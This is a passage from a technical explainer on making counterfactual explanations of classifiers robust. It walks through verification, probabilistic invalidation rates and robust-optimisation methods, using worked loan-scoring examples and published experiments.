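Leofante and Lomuscio turned these checks into two procedures. The first checks whether an explanation produced by another method is δ-robust for a δ chosen by the user. The second finds a counterfactual itself and then measures its radius by binary search. They outlined both procedures at the AAMAS conference in 2023 and presented the full-length paper at EUMAS in Naples that September.

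Leofante told SAIL that theirs was the first approach with exhaustive guarantees of robustness. The survey by Jiang and colleagues, which he co-wrote, partly supports this. Of the nine methods it lists for noisy execution, only the one Leofante described uses formal verification. However, it also lists a method by Maragno and others, from the same year, as having a deterministic guarantee for neural networks, obtained through optimisation.

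Lomuscio had helped develop Venus and VeriNet, the two verifiers used in the experiments. They reduce the number of cases in different ways. Venus looks for dependencies between ReLUs. In the small network with δ = 0.2, for example, h₂ is active when income is above 0.7. Savings are at least 0.4, so the two features then sum to more than 1 and h₁ is active too. Venus can therefore skip the case where h₂ is active and h₁ isn't. VeriNet estimates which ReLU it should split on next to tighten the bounds most, taking into account the effect on units in later layers.

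The first three experiments used a credit-scoring network trained on HELOC, a dataset about home equity lines of credit (loans secured on the borrower's home). The credit-scoring company FICO released the data for a competition on explainable machine learning.

In the first experiment, Leofante and Lomuscio checked explanations from the Contrastive Explanation Method, a popular program that uses gradient search to find both counterfactuals and semifactuals. Both kinds were robust for small values of δ, but most failed when δ was larger. Leofante and Lomuscio consider this understandable, since the method's designers did not aim for robustness.

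The AAMAS paper, a three-page abstract, describes its results only in words, without percentages, radii or running times. "Small" could mean a thousandth of a feature's range or a twentieth, so the result is hard to compare with the attacks by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who invalidated standard advice with shifts of at most a hundredth of a standard deviation. The two findings may well agree, because gradient searches often stop slightly past the boundary, which is enough to keep an explanation valid within a very small radius.

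The second experiment generated counterfactuals and certificates together. A verifier first searches a region around the original application for an approval. If it proves there is none, the region contains no counterfactual. If it finds one, that point becomes the counterfactual, and a binary search measures how far it can shift, ending when it finds the largest robust δ or reaches a stopping condition. The counterfactuals had small radii on average.

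The small network shows why a verified counterfactual isn't necessarily robust. For the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the region within 0.2 of her application includes (0.7, 0.6), which has a radius of 0.0667, and (0.55, 0.55), where the score and the radius are both exactly 0. The verifier's first query can correctly return either point. The binary search then measures the radius of that point but doesn't look for a point with a larger one.

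The third experiment added actionability, the requirement that the advice change only features a person can change. Leofante and Lomuscio give the example of an applicant who can improve her education but can't change her ethnicity. Enforcing this in a verifier only requires an extra constraint that holds each unchangeable feature at its original value. They report that the procedure still produced counterfactuals with certificates on the HELOC data.

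Such constraints can reduce the largest radius available. Suppose the applicant in the small network can't raise her savings above £25,000. The bank would then approve her at incomes between £60,000 and £75,000. If the box lets both features vary, no advised income has a radius above about 0.043. If her savings are certain to stay at £25,000, the box needs to cover only changes in income, and advice of £67,500 has a radius of 0.075. It makes sense to hold a feature such as ethnicity fixed in both the advice and the box, but savings can drift, so the box should let them vary.

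### Changes in brightness and contrast

The fourth experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs taken in widely varying light and weather. Leofante and Lomuscio trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, to recognise the signs. The user chooses a range of changes in contrast and brightness, and a verifier checks whether the network recognises the sign correctly throughout that range.

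The usual model of such changes is:

new pixel value = α · old pixel value + β

Here α controls the contrast and β the brightness, and the photograph is unchanged when α = 1 and β = 0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, α is between 0.8 and 1.2, and β is between −0.1 and 0.1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

All the pixels share the same α and β, so the verifier has to search over only two numbers, even if the image has thousands of pixels. A δ-box that covered the same photographs would need a δ of 0.3, because a white pixel can change by that much under these limits, and every pixel in the box could vary independently. Most images in that box would be noise that no change in lighting could produce, and the network would probably misclassify at least one of them. Restricting the query to lighting changes therefore allows the verifier to certify much larger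 changes, but only of this kind.

If the proof succeeds, the user can move two sliders, one for α and one for β, to generate semifactuals, which are altered photographs that the network is guaranteed to recognise. If the proof fails, the program returns an example of conditions in which the network misclassifies the sign. Someone deciding whether the network is safe to use at dusk would learn more from that example than from a radius.

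### Choosing explanations by radius

Leofante and Lomuscio suggest that a regulator could filter explanations by radius. We can illustrate this with five pieces of advice that the bank in the small-network example could give the applicant with an income of £50,000 and savings of £25,000.

| Advised income | Advised savings | Score | Radius | Certified income tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £55,000 | £27,500 | 0 | 0 | £0 |
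| £60,000 | £30,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | £5,000 |
| £65,000 | £30,000 | 0.15 | 0.075 | £7,500 |
| £70,000 | £30,000 | 0.20 | 0.0667 | £6,666 |
| £70,000 | £35,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | £10,000 |

A regulator who required a radius of at least 0.07 would accept the third and fifth rows. In the fourth row, the applicant must earn £5,000 more than in the third and gets a higher score, but the radius is smaller because the penalty on income begins at £70,000. A bank that ranked its advice by score would choose the fourth row over the third, giving the applicant a harder target with less room for error.

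Filtering explanations at a fixed threshold takes less computation than measuring how large a change each one withstands. The bank can accept or reject each explanation with one check at δ = 0.07. It needs a binary search only if it wants to rank explanations or tell applicants how much leeway they have.

The threshold should reflect how far people miss their targets. If applicants' incomes usually end up within £5,000 of the advice and their savings within £2,500, a threshold of 0.05 covers them. A stricter threshold would discard advice that most applicants could have followed safely, and may leave some with no advice. Radii from different banks are comparable only if the banks scale the features the same way. If one bank's income scale runs to £200,000 instead of £100,000, a radius of 0.05 covers £10,000 of income instead of £5,000.

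### Resistance to one particular mistake

A loan decision has only two outcomes, but a traffic sign can be mistaken for many others. The sign's radius depends on the nearest wrong class, which may not be the one that matters most. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (July 2026), Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the example of a stop sign whose nearest alternative is "no passing", although confusing it with a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. They criticise Leofante and Lomuscio's method because its analysis tends towards the nearest alternative, whatever the risk.

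Their own method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class. Like the brightness experiment, it changes the original image, so it produces semifactuals and doesn't test advice that someone has to carry out. It fixes the size of the change and uses binary search to find how many pixels can change by that amount at once. Binary search works here for the same reason it works for the radius, since allowing more pixels to change can only add possible outcomes.

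ViTaX first ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous class. In an illustration with 16 features, the proof fails when all 16 may change, fails for the top eight, succeeds for the top four, fails for six and succeeds for five. This guarantees that no change of the chosen size to those five features can make the network classify the image as the dangerous class. In the form that Wang and colleagues tested, the guarantee covers only that class, so the network might still classify the stop sign as "no passing".

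Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX took an average of 47 seconds per explanation on 100 correctly classified traffic signs. VeriX, an earlier verification method that considers every other class, took 1,536 seconds. On handwritten digits, the averages were 12 and 700 seconds. ViTaX is faster partly because it solves a narrower problem.

They also measured how much an incomplete solver weakens the guarantee. On a small digit network, an exact solver took 30.7 seconds and certified an average of 130 pixels, while an incomplete one took 2.0 seconds and certified 111. The certified set is the largest group in the ranking that the solver can prove harmless, so when a loose bound makes it smaller, the user only gets a weaker guarantee. This is an exception to Wang and colleagues' general view that a smaller set is better because it makes a more focused explanation.

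For larger networks, with up to about 694,000 parameters, another solver, CP-Star, took less than 70 seconds per explanation. On the small digit network, CP-Star certified an average of 130.28 pixels, slightly more than the exact solver's 129.66. A solver that never certifies anything false can't certify more than an exact one on the same images with the same ranking. Either the exact solver stopped early on some images or some of CP-Star's certificates were not proofs, so the results for the larger networks are less certain than the word "verified" suggests.

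## How often does an explanation fail under random changes?

The robustness radius depends on the worst combination of errors, even if almost nobody would make it. In the small loan network, the advice to reach £70,000 and £30,000 is not robust for δ = 0.07. But if every point in the δ = 0.07 box is equally likely, the advice fails and the loan is refused only about 0.13% of the time. An applicant who expects ordinary mistakes rather than an attack might accept that risk to avoid a harder target.

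### The invalidation rate

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the recourse that the bank prescribes, such as a raise of $500, from the one that the applicant carries out, which might be $505 or $499.95. The paper treats the difference as a random perturbation and defines the invalidation rate as the probability that it leads the bank to refuse the applicant again.

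If the errors in the features are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), a linear model has a simple formula:

invalidation rate = 1 − Φ(score / (SD · ‖w‖))

Here, score is the counterfactual's score, and SD is the standard deviation of the error in each feature. ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

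The formula works because each error changes the score by the error times its weight, so the total change is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of SD · ‖w‖. The advice fails if the total change lowers the score by more than its margin above 0, so the failure rate depends on the margin divided by that standard deviation.

In the linear example, the weights are 3 and 1, so ‖w‖ is √10, or about 3.16. The advice (0.58, 0.46) has a score of 0.2. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is £5,000 of income and £2,500 of savings, the score has a standard deviation of 0.158. The failure rate is then 1 − Φ(1.265), or about 10%. For the advice that requires the smallest change, which has a score of 0, the failure rate is 1 − Φ(0), or 50%.

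The robustness radius of the advice (0.58, 0.46) is 0.05, and about 53% of these random errors fall outside the certified box. Most of the errors outside the box do no harm, because the applicant earns more than advised or because a gain in one feature makes up for a shortfall in the other.

Random errors cancel out more often when a model has more features. Suppose a model has 25 equally weighted features, and the advice has just enough margin to survive an error of one standard deviation in every feature at once, all in the worst direction. That margin is five standard deviations of the resulting error in the score, so random errors would make the advice fail about three times in ten million.

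### What a lower rate costs

Turning the formula round gives the score that the advice needs for a chosen rate r:

score = SD · ‖w‖ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For a failure rate of 5%, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the score has to be about 0.26. The table gives the nearest advice, by straight-line distance, for the applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £20,000, using the same errors as before and rounding to the nearest £100.

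| Invalidation rate | Score needed | Advised income | Advised savings | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | £52,000 | £22,000 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.06 | £53,800 | £22,300 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.20 | £58,100 | £23,000 | 0.051 |
| 5% | 0.26 | £59,800 | £23,300 | 0.065 |
| 1% | 0.37 | £63,000 | £23,800 | 0.092 |
| 0.1% | 0.49 | £66,700 | £24,400 | 0.122 |

Lowering the invalidation rate from 50% to 35% adds £1,800 to the income target, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% adds £3,700. Advice with a 5% invalidation rate requires an income of £59,800. A worst-case guarantee over a box that contains 95% of the errors, which extends about 0.112 in each direction, requires about £65,400.

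*Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) also reports a practical link, for another type of model, between choosing counterfactuals by the model's confidence and their robustness to noisy execution.

For a neural network, Pawelczyk and colleagues replace the weights with the gradient at the counterfactual. This treats the network as linear nearby, which can make the estimated failure rate far too low. In the small loan network, the advice (0.7, 0.6) has a score of 0.2. Just below an income of £70,000, the gradient is (1, 1), and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.23%. The actual rate is about 3.9%, because the penalty on higher incomes starts at exactly £70,000. An applicant who asked for a failure rate of at most 1% would wrongly believe that her advice met that limit.

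### Letting the applicant choose the rate

Pawelczyk and colleagues built a search method, PROBE, on this formula. The applicant chooses the rate r that she will accept, and the program minimises:

λ₁ · max(0, rate − r) + λ₂ · loss + λ₃ · cost

The loss and cost terms come from the ordinary relaxed search. The new first term penalises advice only when its estimated failure rate exceeds r. The formula for this rate has a slope that the program can follow, unlike a simple count of failures.

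A random forest needs a different formula because it divides the inputs into boxes, each with a fixed decision. The probability that Gaussian errors move an input into a particular box is the product of one probability per feature. The invalidation rate is the sum of the box probabilities over all boxes where the decision is a refusal. Because the boxes of a whole forest are too complicated to list, Pawelczyk and colleagues train a single decision tree to imitate the forest and calculate the rate for the tree. The result is exact for the tree but may be wrong for the forest.

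They tested PROBE on the Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit datasets. The last records whether 150,000 borrowers ran into financial distress within two years. On each dataset, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and added Gaussian errors with a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, or £10,000 of income on the bank's scale. For each counterfactual they drew 10,000 perturbations, enough to estimate the failure rate with a typical error of at most half a percentage point.

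The baselines were four earlier methods: the search by Wachter and colleagues, DiCE, a random search, and a method based on integer programming. Their advice failed up to 50% of the time on average, and up to 61% for the worst individual cases. For a linear classifier, valid advice can't fail more than half the time under such errors, because every error that lowers the score is as likely as an opposite error that raises it. The 61% therefore likely came from a neural network, probably with advice in a narrow approved region.

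With a target of 35%, PROBE's advice failed between 24% and 35% of the time on average. Lowering the failure rate could require larger changes. For the network trained on Adult, PROBE reduced the average failure rate from 50% with the method of Wachter and colleagues to 35%, but the average sum of changes rose from 0.30 to 1.43. On the credit data, the failure rate fell from 43% to 25%, and the sum of changes rose from 0.26 to 0.47.

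Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared PROBE with two worst-case methods, the one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and ROAR, which guards against changes to the model. They claim that PROBE's advice requires changes a third as large and is more robust. The first claim is roughly right for linear classifiers, where the other methods required changes 1.7 to 4.7 times as large. But the second conflicts with their own results for ROAR, whose advice failed at most 1% of the time on average in five of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. PROBE required smaller changes largely because its target allowed its advice to fail about one time in three.

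The worst-case methods had trouble with neural networks. The method by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found advice for only 2% to 6% of people, and that advice failed about half the time. ROAR found advice for nearly everyone on two datasets, but the changes it advised were 8 and 14 times as large as PROBE's. On the credit data, it found advice for only 6% of people.

The comparison also favours PROBE because it uses the measure that PROBE optimises, the average failure rate under Gaussian errors. Worst-case methods try to increase the smallest change that breaks the advice, but Pawelczyk and colleagues don't report this for PROBE. Their settings were also uneven. They gave the method by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues a tolerance of 0.01, which matched the variance of the errors, but the standard deviation was 0.1, ten times the tolerance.

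### An upper bound on the rate

PROBE stops when its estimate of the failure rate meets the target, but the true rate may still be higher. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) introduces CROCO, a method designed to avoid this by using an upper bound on the rate. CROCO works with any distribution of errors.

The bound uses the probability of approval that many classifiers calculate before they decide. Suppose the bank approves applications when this probability is above 0.5. CROCO calculates the average probability of refusal over the perturbed applications, and Guyomard and colleagues call this average the soft invalidation rate. Every application that the bank refuses has a refusal probability of at least 0.5, so the share of refusals is at most twice the average.

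CROCO estimates the average from K random perturbations and adds a safety margin m. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound is:

invalidation rate ≤ 2 · (estimated soft rate + m)

For a given counterfactual, the probability that this bound is wrong is at most exp(−2m²K). Guyomard and colleagues used K = 500 and m = 0.1, so this probability is less than one in 20,000.

The bound can be much higher than the true rate. If the classifier gives every perturbed application an 80% probability of approval, the bank approves them all and the true rate is 0. But the soft rate is 0.2, so the bound is 0.6. Even if the soft rate is 0, the margin alone makes the bound 0.2. Guyomard and colleagues set targets between 5% and 35%, and with these settings CROCO could not guarantee any target below 20%. Reducing the margin m to 0.01 would lower that limit to 2%, but keeping the confidence at 99.9% would then take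 about 35,000 perturbations.

Guyomard and colleagues compared CROCO with PROBE on the same three datasets, using neural networks, four sizes of error and 500 counterfactuals for each setting. On the credit data, CROCO's counterfactuals failed less often than PROBE's and required smaller changes at every size of error. The same was true on COMPAS, except with the smallest errors, where CROCO's counterfactuals still failed less often but required larger changes. On Adult, PROBE was unstable, and its average failure rate sometimes exceeded the target.

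PROBE's rates for individual applicants also often exceeded the target, whereas CROCO's were typically lower. Averaging may explain part of the contrast with PROBE's original experiments, since an average of 34% meets a target of 35% even if many applicants have a higher rate. Guyomard and colleagues never measured a rate above CROCO's bound, which supports the bound even where it was too high to prove that the advice had met its target.

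### What a sample can guarantee

A bank can also test advice after finding it, without a special search method. It draws random errors, adds them to the counterfactual and runs the classifier on the results. Suppose it draws 299 perturbations and none of them brings back the refusal. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean result would be:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

Advice with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs 2,995 perturbations without a failure.

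These numbers don't depend on how many features the application has or how large the network is. The test works for a random forest or for a model whose internals are secret, but its result depends partly on chance, unlike a complete verifier's answer.

The confidence applies only to a single test of advice that the bank has already chosen. If the bank keeps testing different recommendations until one passes, it is more likely to accept a bad one. With 20 recommendations that each have a failure rate of exactly 1%, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. A search that checks its estimate after every step has a similar problem, so the bank should test the final advice on new perturbations.

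The guarantee also depends on the assumed errors. In the linear example, the rate was 10% with independent errors that were equally likely to be positive or negative. If people instead fall short by an average of £2,000 on income and £1,000 on savings, with the same spread, the rate is 22%. If the errors have no such bias but always move income and savings together, it is 16%. Neither PROBE nor CROCO estimates the errors from what applicants do, and drawing more samples can't correct a wrong assumption about them.

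### Measuring the failing share of a region

A verifier normally returns one failing point, which doesn't show how many there are. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use a verifier to measure the violation rate, the share of a region in which a network breaks a required property. For a box around a counterfactual, this is the invalidation rate when every point in the box is equally likely.

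Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses a verifier to check whether the region contains a failure and whether it contains a success. If there is no failure, the failing share is 0, and if there is no success, it is 1. If the region contains both, the program halves it and repeats the checks on each half. Adding up the failing pieces gives the share for the whole region. The pieces along a slanted boundary would need endless halving, so the method treats the inputs as points on a fine grid, with a limited number of decimal places.

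This count includes every failure on the grid, even rare ones that a sample could miss. But counting is even harder than ordinary verification. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3SAT formula, while verification only requires finding out whether there is one. In their experiments, exact counts took between three and four hours for small networks with two inputs, and none finished within 24 hours for networks with five or more.

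They therefore also developed an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples some failures, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After several cuts, the remaining piece is small enough to count its failures exactly, and the program doubles that count once for each cut. This estimate is correct on average even if the cuts are uneven. The program repeats this process 350 times, lowers each estimate slightly and keeps the smallest. The chance that this result exceeds the true share of failures is less than 1%. Doing the same for successes gives an upper limit on the share of failures.

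For one network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, CountingProVe took four hours to estimate the failing share at between 2.35% and 5.22%. Plain sampling could do about as well, since roughly 12,000 random inputs are enough to estimate any share to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, and a small network can process them very quickly. CountingProVe also gives up the certainty of exact counting, and its intervals would be far too wide to measure a share of one in 780.

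*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) bounds the probability directly and allows non-uniform errors. Like ordinary branch and bound, it splits the network's ReLUs into active and inactive cases. For each case, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the input belongs to that case and gets a positive score. It adds up the bounds and keeps splitting until they show whether the total probability reaches the required level.

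The small loan network needs only one split, at an income of £70,000. With a standard deviation of 0.05, failures at lower incomes have a probability of about 0.23%, and failures at higher incomes about 3.68%. These add up to the 3.9% failure rate that the gradient formula missed. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. With Gaussian errors, it can calculate the probability for each case directly from the distribution. With other errors, it may have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which makes them uncertain again. They tested the method on image classifiers and verification benchmarks, so its speed on counterfactuals is unknown.

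### Why a low rate doesn't stop an attacker

If a failing point is within reach, an attacker can choose it every time instead of drawing errors at random, however small its share of the box. In the loan network with δ = 0.07, the advice would pass a test with 299 perturbations drawn uniformly at random about 68% of the time. The bank would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, since the true rate is about 0.13%. But an attacker who moves the application to (0.77, 0.53) still gets it refused.

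Applications with many features give an attacker a further advantage. Suppose a linear model has 100 features with equal weights, and the bank offers advice with an invalidation rate of 5%. Random errors mostly cancel, so the bank needs only a modest margin. An attacker who shifts all 100 features in the harmful direction can reach the boundary by moving each one about a sixth of a standard deviation. Each altered value would be closer to the advised value than an honest applicant's usually is, so checking the features one at a time would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

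## Can explanations be built to withstand changes?

An attacker can use any failing point within reach, so advice that has to withstand an attack must be valid at every point in the box. A bank could generate ordinary advice and discard whatever a verifier rejects. But cheapest advice has a radius of 0, so the bank would discard nearly all of it. It makes more sense to build robustness into the search:

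minimise cost(x, x′) subject to score(x′ + σ) ≥ 0 for every σ with ‖σ‖∞ ≤ δ

The solution is the δ-robust counterfactual that changes the input least. δ-robustness allows no failures, whereas PROBE and CROCO let a counterfactual fail under a chosen share of random perturbations.

### Raising the bar for a linear model

The condition stands for infinitely many constraints, one for each σ in the box. For a linear model they reduce to one, because the worst-case loss of score is the same wherever x′ is. By the radius formula, the advice is δ-robust exactly when:

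score(x′) ≥ δ · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the linear example the weights are 3 and 1, so δ = 0.1 requires a score of 0.4. The applicant at (0.40, 0.40) has a score of −0.4 and must gain 0.8 points instead of 0.4. She has to move twice as far in the same direction, 0.253 instead of 0.126, to reach (0.64, 0.48). The bank therefore advises an income of £64,000 and savings of £24,000, whereas the nearest counterfactual was £52,000 and £22,000. With the new advice, she can miss the income target by £10,000 and the savings target by £5,000 at the same time and still be approved.

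Robustness adds the same distance, 0.126, for every applicant, so the proportional increase is larger for people who were almost approved. Someone with a score of −0.1 would have to go five times as far as they would without robustness.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues derive an upper limit on this relative price. It assumes that people can change the actionable features as far as necessary and that no feature influences another. With the ∞-norm, the limit is:

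extra cost / ordinary cost ≤ δ · (sum of all absolute weights) / (score gained by the ordinary advice)

For the first applicant, the limit is 0.1 · 4 / 0.4 = 1, or 100% extra, which is exactly the extra amount she needs. Now suppose the model also uses her age, with a weight of 2. She can't control her age, but it may change while she saves, so she needs a reserve against that too. The limit rises to 0.1 · 6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or 150%.

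For a linear model, robustness only raises the score that a counterfactual must reach. The bank can therefore produce robust advice by running any existing counterfactual search with the higher threshold, including searches that keep the advice realistic or treat groups fairly.

For a neural network, no single threshold works, because the most damaging perturbation depends on where the advice is. In the small loan network, advice of £70,000 and £30,000 scores higher than advice of £65,000 and £30,000 but has a smaller radius.

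### Adding one breaking change at a time

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, solve the problem for networks and decision trees. Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best decision that stays acceptable in every case within a given set. Their method keeps a list of perturbations, which at first contains only "no change", and alternates between two searches:

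1. Find the cheapest counterfactual that is valid under every perturbation on the list.
2. Search the whole box around it for the perturbation that gives the lowest score.
3. If that score is negative, add the perturbation to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 is the attacker's problem described earlier, which the verifier also has to solve. For ReLU networks, Maragno and colleagues write both searches as mixed-integer programs, so the solver finds the global minimum instead of a local one.

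In the small loan network example, an applicant has an income of £60,000 and savings of £10,000. Her scaled features add up to only 0.8, so both ReLUs return 0 and her score is −0.1. The bank wants δ = 0.05 and uses straight-line distance to measure how much a counterfactual changes her features.

| Round | Advised income | Advised savings | Distance | Most damaging change | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
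| 1 | £70,000 | £20,000 | 0.224 | income +£5,000, savings −£2,500 | −0.15 |
| 2 | £65,000 | £22,500 | 0.255 | income −£5,000, savings −£2,500 | −0.10 |
| 3 | £68,333 | £25,833 | 0.327 | either of these | 0 |

The first round gives the ordinary advice, which asks for the smallest change but fails if she earns more and saves less than advised. The second round moves her away from the penalty on high incomes, but its advice fails if she both earns and saves less than advised. The third round satisfies both constraints, and the second search finds no refusal in the box. This robust advice is 46% further from her application than the ordinary advice.

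The distance never shrinks from one round to the next, because each new constraint removes options. The radius doesn't always grow, though. It is 0 in the first two rounds of this example, and Maragno and colleagues saw it rise and fall in their own runs.

### Why the search ends with a guarantee

When the second search finds no refusal, the counterfactual is robust. It also makes the smallest change of any robust counterfactual, since the first search applied only some of the required constraints and adding the rest could not have produced a smaller one.

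In practice, the method stops once the worst score is no lower than −ε, where ε is a small tolerance. It will eventually stop if the search space is bounded and the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L points per unit of distance. If some perturbation brings the current advice below −ε, all later advice must score at least 0 under that perturbation, so it must be more than ε/L away. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a bounded space.

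The guarantee is then that no perturbation in the box takes the score below −ε. Maragno and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth. A bank that wants no gap can require a score of ε instead of 0 in the search.

ReLU networks are Lipschitz continuous, but decision trees aren't. A tree sorts inputs into regions called leaves and gives every input in a leaf the same score, so the score jumps at the edges. Maragno and colleagues construct a classifier with such jumps on which the method never ends. It gives all refusals the same score, so the second search may return any of them, not necessarily the most informative one. With unlucky choices, each round moves the advice only a quarter as far as the round before, and the advice stalls two thirds of the way to a robust point.

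To fix this, they replace the tree's score with one that falls steadily from the edge of a refusing leaf towards its interior. The second search then looks for the perturbation that lands deepest inside a refusing leaf. The new score gives the same decision as the tree except exactly on the edges of leaves, where it may count a refusal as an approval. The same construction works for random forests and gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

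### Whole regions of valid advice

Because every point in the final box is valid, the bank can give the applicant the whole box. In the example, she can combine any income from about £63,300 to £73,300 with any savings from about £23,300 to £28,300. Maragno and colleagues recommend the ∞-norm because it gives each feature an interval that doesn't depend on the others. With straight-line distance, the region would be round, and the range of acceptable savings would depend on her income.

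The intervals describe one safe region, and advice outside it may also be valid. The bank would also approve her at £68,333 with savings of £30,000, although she might read the upper limit as a warning against saving more. Röber and Goedhart, who co-wrote the paper, later tested interval explanations in the house-price experiment but didn't ask participants to carry out any advice.

The method perturbs only numerical features and keeps categorical ones, such as type of employment, at their original values. Letting categorical features vary would change the second search, because the set of possible perturbations would no longer be a simple box.

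### Running times

Maragno and colleagues tested the method on 20 cases from each of three datasets. They scaled features from 0 to 1 and limited each case to 1,000 seconds on a laptop-class processor. The table gives results for δ = 0.05 on two of the datasets. The times are averages over the runs that finished.

| Model | Diabetes (8 features) | Ionosphere (34 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, up to 10 levels | 9 s | 4 s |
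| Network with 10 hidden units | 1 s | 3 s |
| Network with 100 hidden units | 6 s | 290 s, 10 of 20 unfinished |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 454 s, 13 of 20 unfinished | 156 s, 16 of 20 unfinished |
| Gradient boosting, 100 trees | all 20 unfinished | 537 s, 17 of 20 unfinished |

Maragno and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the model matters more than the number of features. That fits the results for tree ensembles, but the larger network became much slower on the dataset with more features.

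Finding a perturbation that breaks the advice takes little time, and about the same amount in every round. The search for new advice slows the method down, because each perturbation on the list adds another copy of the model to the mixed-integer program. In the boosted model that Maragno and colleagues examined, the search time grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

An unfinished run can still be useful because the program can measure the radius of the advice from every round. For the boosted trees on the Diabetes data, the best radius averaged 0.022, a little under half the requested radius. For the network with 100 hidden units on Ionosphere, it was 0.000, so the advice would have had no usable margin.

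These models are small, and the measurements date from 2023. According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have together made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. But a longer list of perturbations still makes the program larger.

For a single decision tree, a shortcut is to require the whole box to fit inside one approving leaf. This is much faster, and a larger δ doesn't slow it down. But it excludes boxes that extend over several approving leaves, so it recommends larger changes, and the difference grows with δ.

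### The price of robustness

In a linear model the extra distance is proportional to δ, but trees behave less smoothly. For a tree with up to ten levels on the Diabetes data, Maragno and colleagues found that the average distance rose with δ and sometimes jumped, for example at around 0.06. They attribute the jumps to changes of leaf, which happen when the growing box no longer fits in its current leaf. A bank can plot distance against δ and choose a δ just below a jump.

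If the bank knows how people's errors are distributed, it can choose a box that contains, say, 95% of them. With independent Gaussian errors and two features, the box has to extend 2.2 standard deviations in each direction. With 25 features it has to extend 3.1, because all 25 errors must stay inside at once.

The number of features affects the added distance even more. In a linear model with 25 equal weights, protection over that box adds about 15 standard deviations to the straight-line distance, while limiting the invalidation rate to 5% adds only 1.6. Maragno and colleagues acknowledge that choosing δ in this way is conservative, since large parts of the box may be far from the boundary. The extra distance is justified mainly when an attacker can shift every feature.

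### The same scheme for a model with correlated features

*Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, February 2026) applies the alternating scheme to another type of model. The classifier describes the approved and rejected cases with separate sets of bell curves and assigns an input to the class under which the input's values are more probable. The average of one feature can depend on others, so the model can represent that people with higher incomes tend to save more.

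They also adapt the set of perturbations to these correlations. If income and savings usually move together, they treat a fall in both as a smaller change than a fall in one and a rise in the other of the same size. The set is then a slanted box, so a δ of 0.05 doesn't mean the same as it does for Maragno and colleagues.

Liao and colleagues prove that the scheme ends with advice that is robust up to the tolerance ε if the program solves both searches exactly. Exact solutions are difficult because the score contains squares and products of features, so they tried two ways of handling these terms.

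One version replaces each product with linear inequalities, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. On the Diabetes data, with the densest network of dependencies and a perturbation limit of 0.05, it took an average of 872 seconds, and one of 25 runs exceeded an hour. In all 24 completed runs, some perturbation within the limit still led to a refusal, although the advice was robust over 99.8% of the requested radius on average. The other version gives the solver the original formula and took 0.07 seconds on the same task. Its advice fell short of the requested radius in only five of the 25 runs, and by a negligible amount. On Ionosphere, the linear version was too slow to use. The version with the original formula usually took seconds if the model included dependencies, but two of 25 runs exceeded an hour.

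Liao and colleagues write in their abstract that the linear version ensures global optimality. In the paper, they concede that the approximation invalidates the convergence guarantee and that the direct version has no global guarantee either. They therefore proved robustness for an ideal form of the procedure, but only measured it for the two programs they ran.

### Faster searches without a proof

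Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method for neural networks also alternates between generating advice and attacking it, but it uses gradients for both. It searches for the worst case, then adjusts the advice toward approval in that case, gradually giving approval more weight relative to cost. It stops once the classifier approves the worst case found. Because the search can end at a local worst case, the method proves robustness only for linear classifiers, where a formula gives the true worst case.

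Maragno and colleagues compared their method with the gradient method on small networks, using ten cases per setting and measuring the radius as straight-line distance. For a requested radius of 0.1, the gradient method succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. For 0.2, it succeeded in at most 40%, and on two datasets it never did. Their own method always succeeded at 0.1, and at 0.2 it failed only on two of the ten Diabetes cases, because it ran out of time. A single case shifts these percentages by ten points, but the difference at 0.2 is too large to attribute to chance.

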